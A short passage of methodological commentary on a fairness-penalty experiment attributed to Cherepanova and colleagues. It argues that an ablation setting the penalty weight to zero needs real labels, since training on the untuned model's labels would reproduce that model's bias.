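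Cherepanova and colleagues' set-up would suit a proper test, since setting the penalty's weight to zero removes the fairness goal and changes nothing else. But the test would need real labels, because a prompt trained without the penalty on the untuned model's labels would mostly learn to repeat that model's answers, including their bias.
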